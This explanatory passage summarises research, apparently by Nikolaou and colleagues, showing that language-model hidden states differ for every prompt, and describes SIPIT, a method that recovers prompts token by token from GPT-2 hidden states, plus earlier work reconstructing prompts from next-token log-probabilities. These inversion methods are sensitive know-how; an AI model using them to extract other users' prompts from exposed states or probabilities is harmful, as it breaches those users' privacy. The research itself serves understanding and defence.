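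They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Someone can still build a model that has collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still in the hidden state. This also makes a successful probe less informative, because the state differs for every prompt and therefore contains the prompt's topic, its first word and whether it praises cruelty, whether or not the model uses them.

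Their method, SIPIT, recovers a prompt one token at a time. Given the tokens recovered so far, it tries candidates for the next one until the model produces the observed hidden state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough, but the researchers leave to future work how to use it efficiently.

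The output probabilities can also identify the prompt. If two final hidden states still differ after the last normalisation, their next-token distributions also differ, provided the unembedding matrix does not completely discard any direction. Nikolaou and colleagues describe two attempts to recover prompts from these probabilities. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues used the log-probabilities at several successive tokens and recovered the exact prompt more often. Neither method guarantees exact recovery.

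These methods use the probabilities themselves, which give far more information than samples do. If a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.00015, anyone who can read its log-probability sees the change at once. Someone who sees only samples would need about 5,000 draws from the same point in the text, on average, before the evidence favored a change by 20 to 1, and an ordinary conversation provides only one draw.
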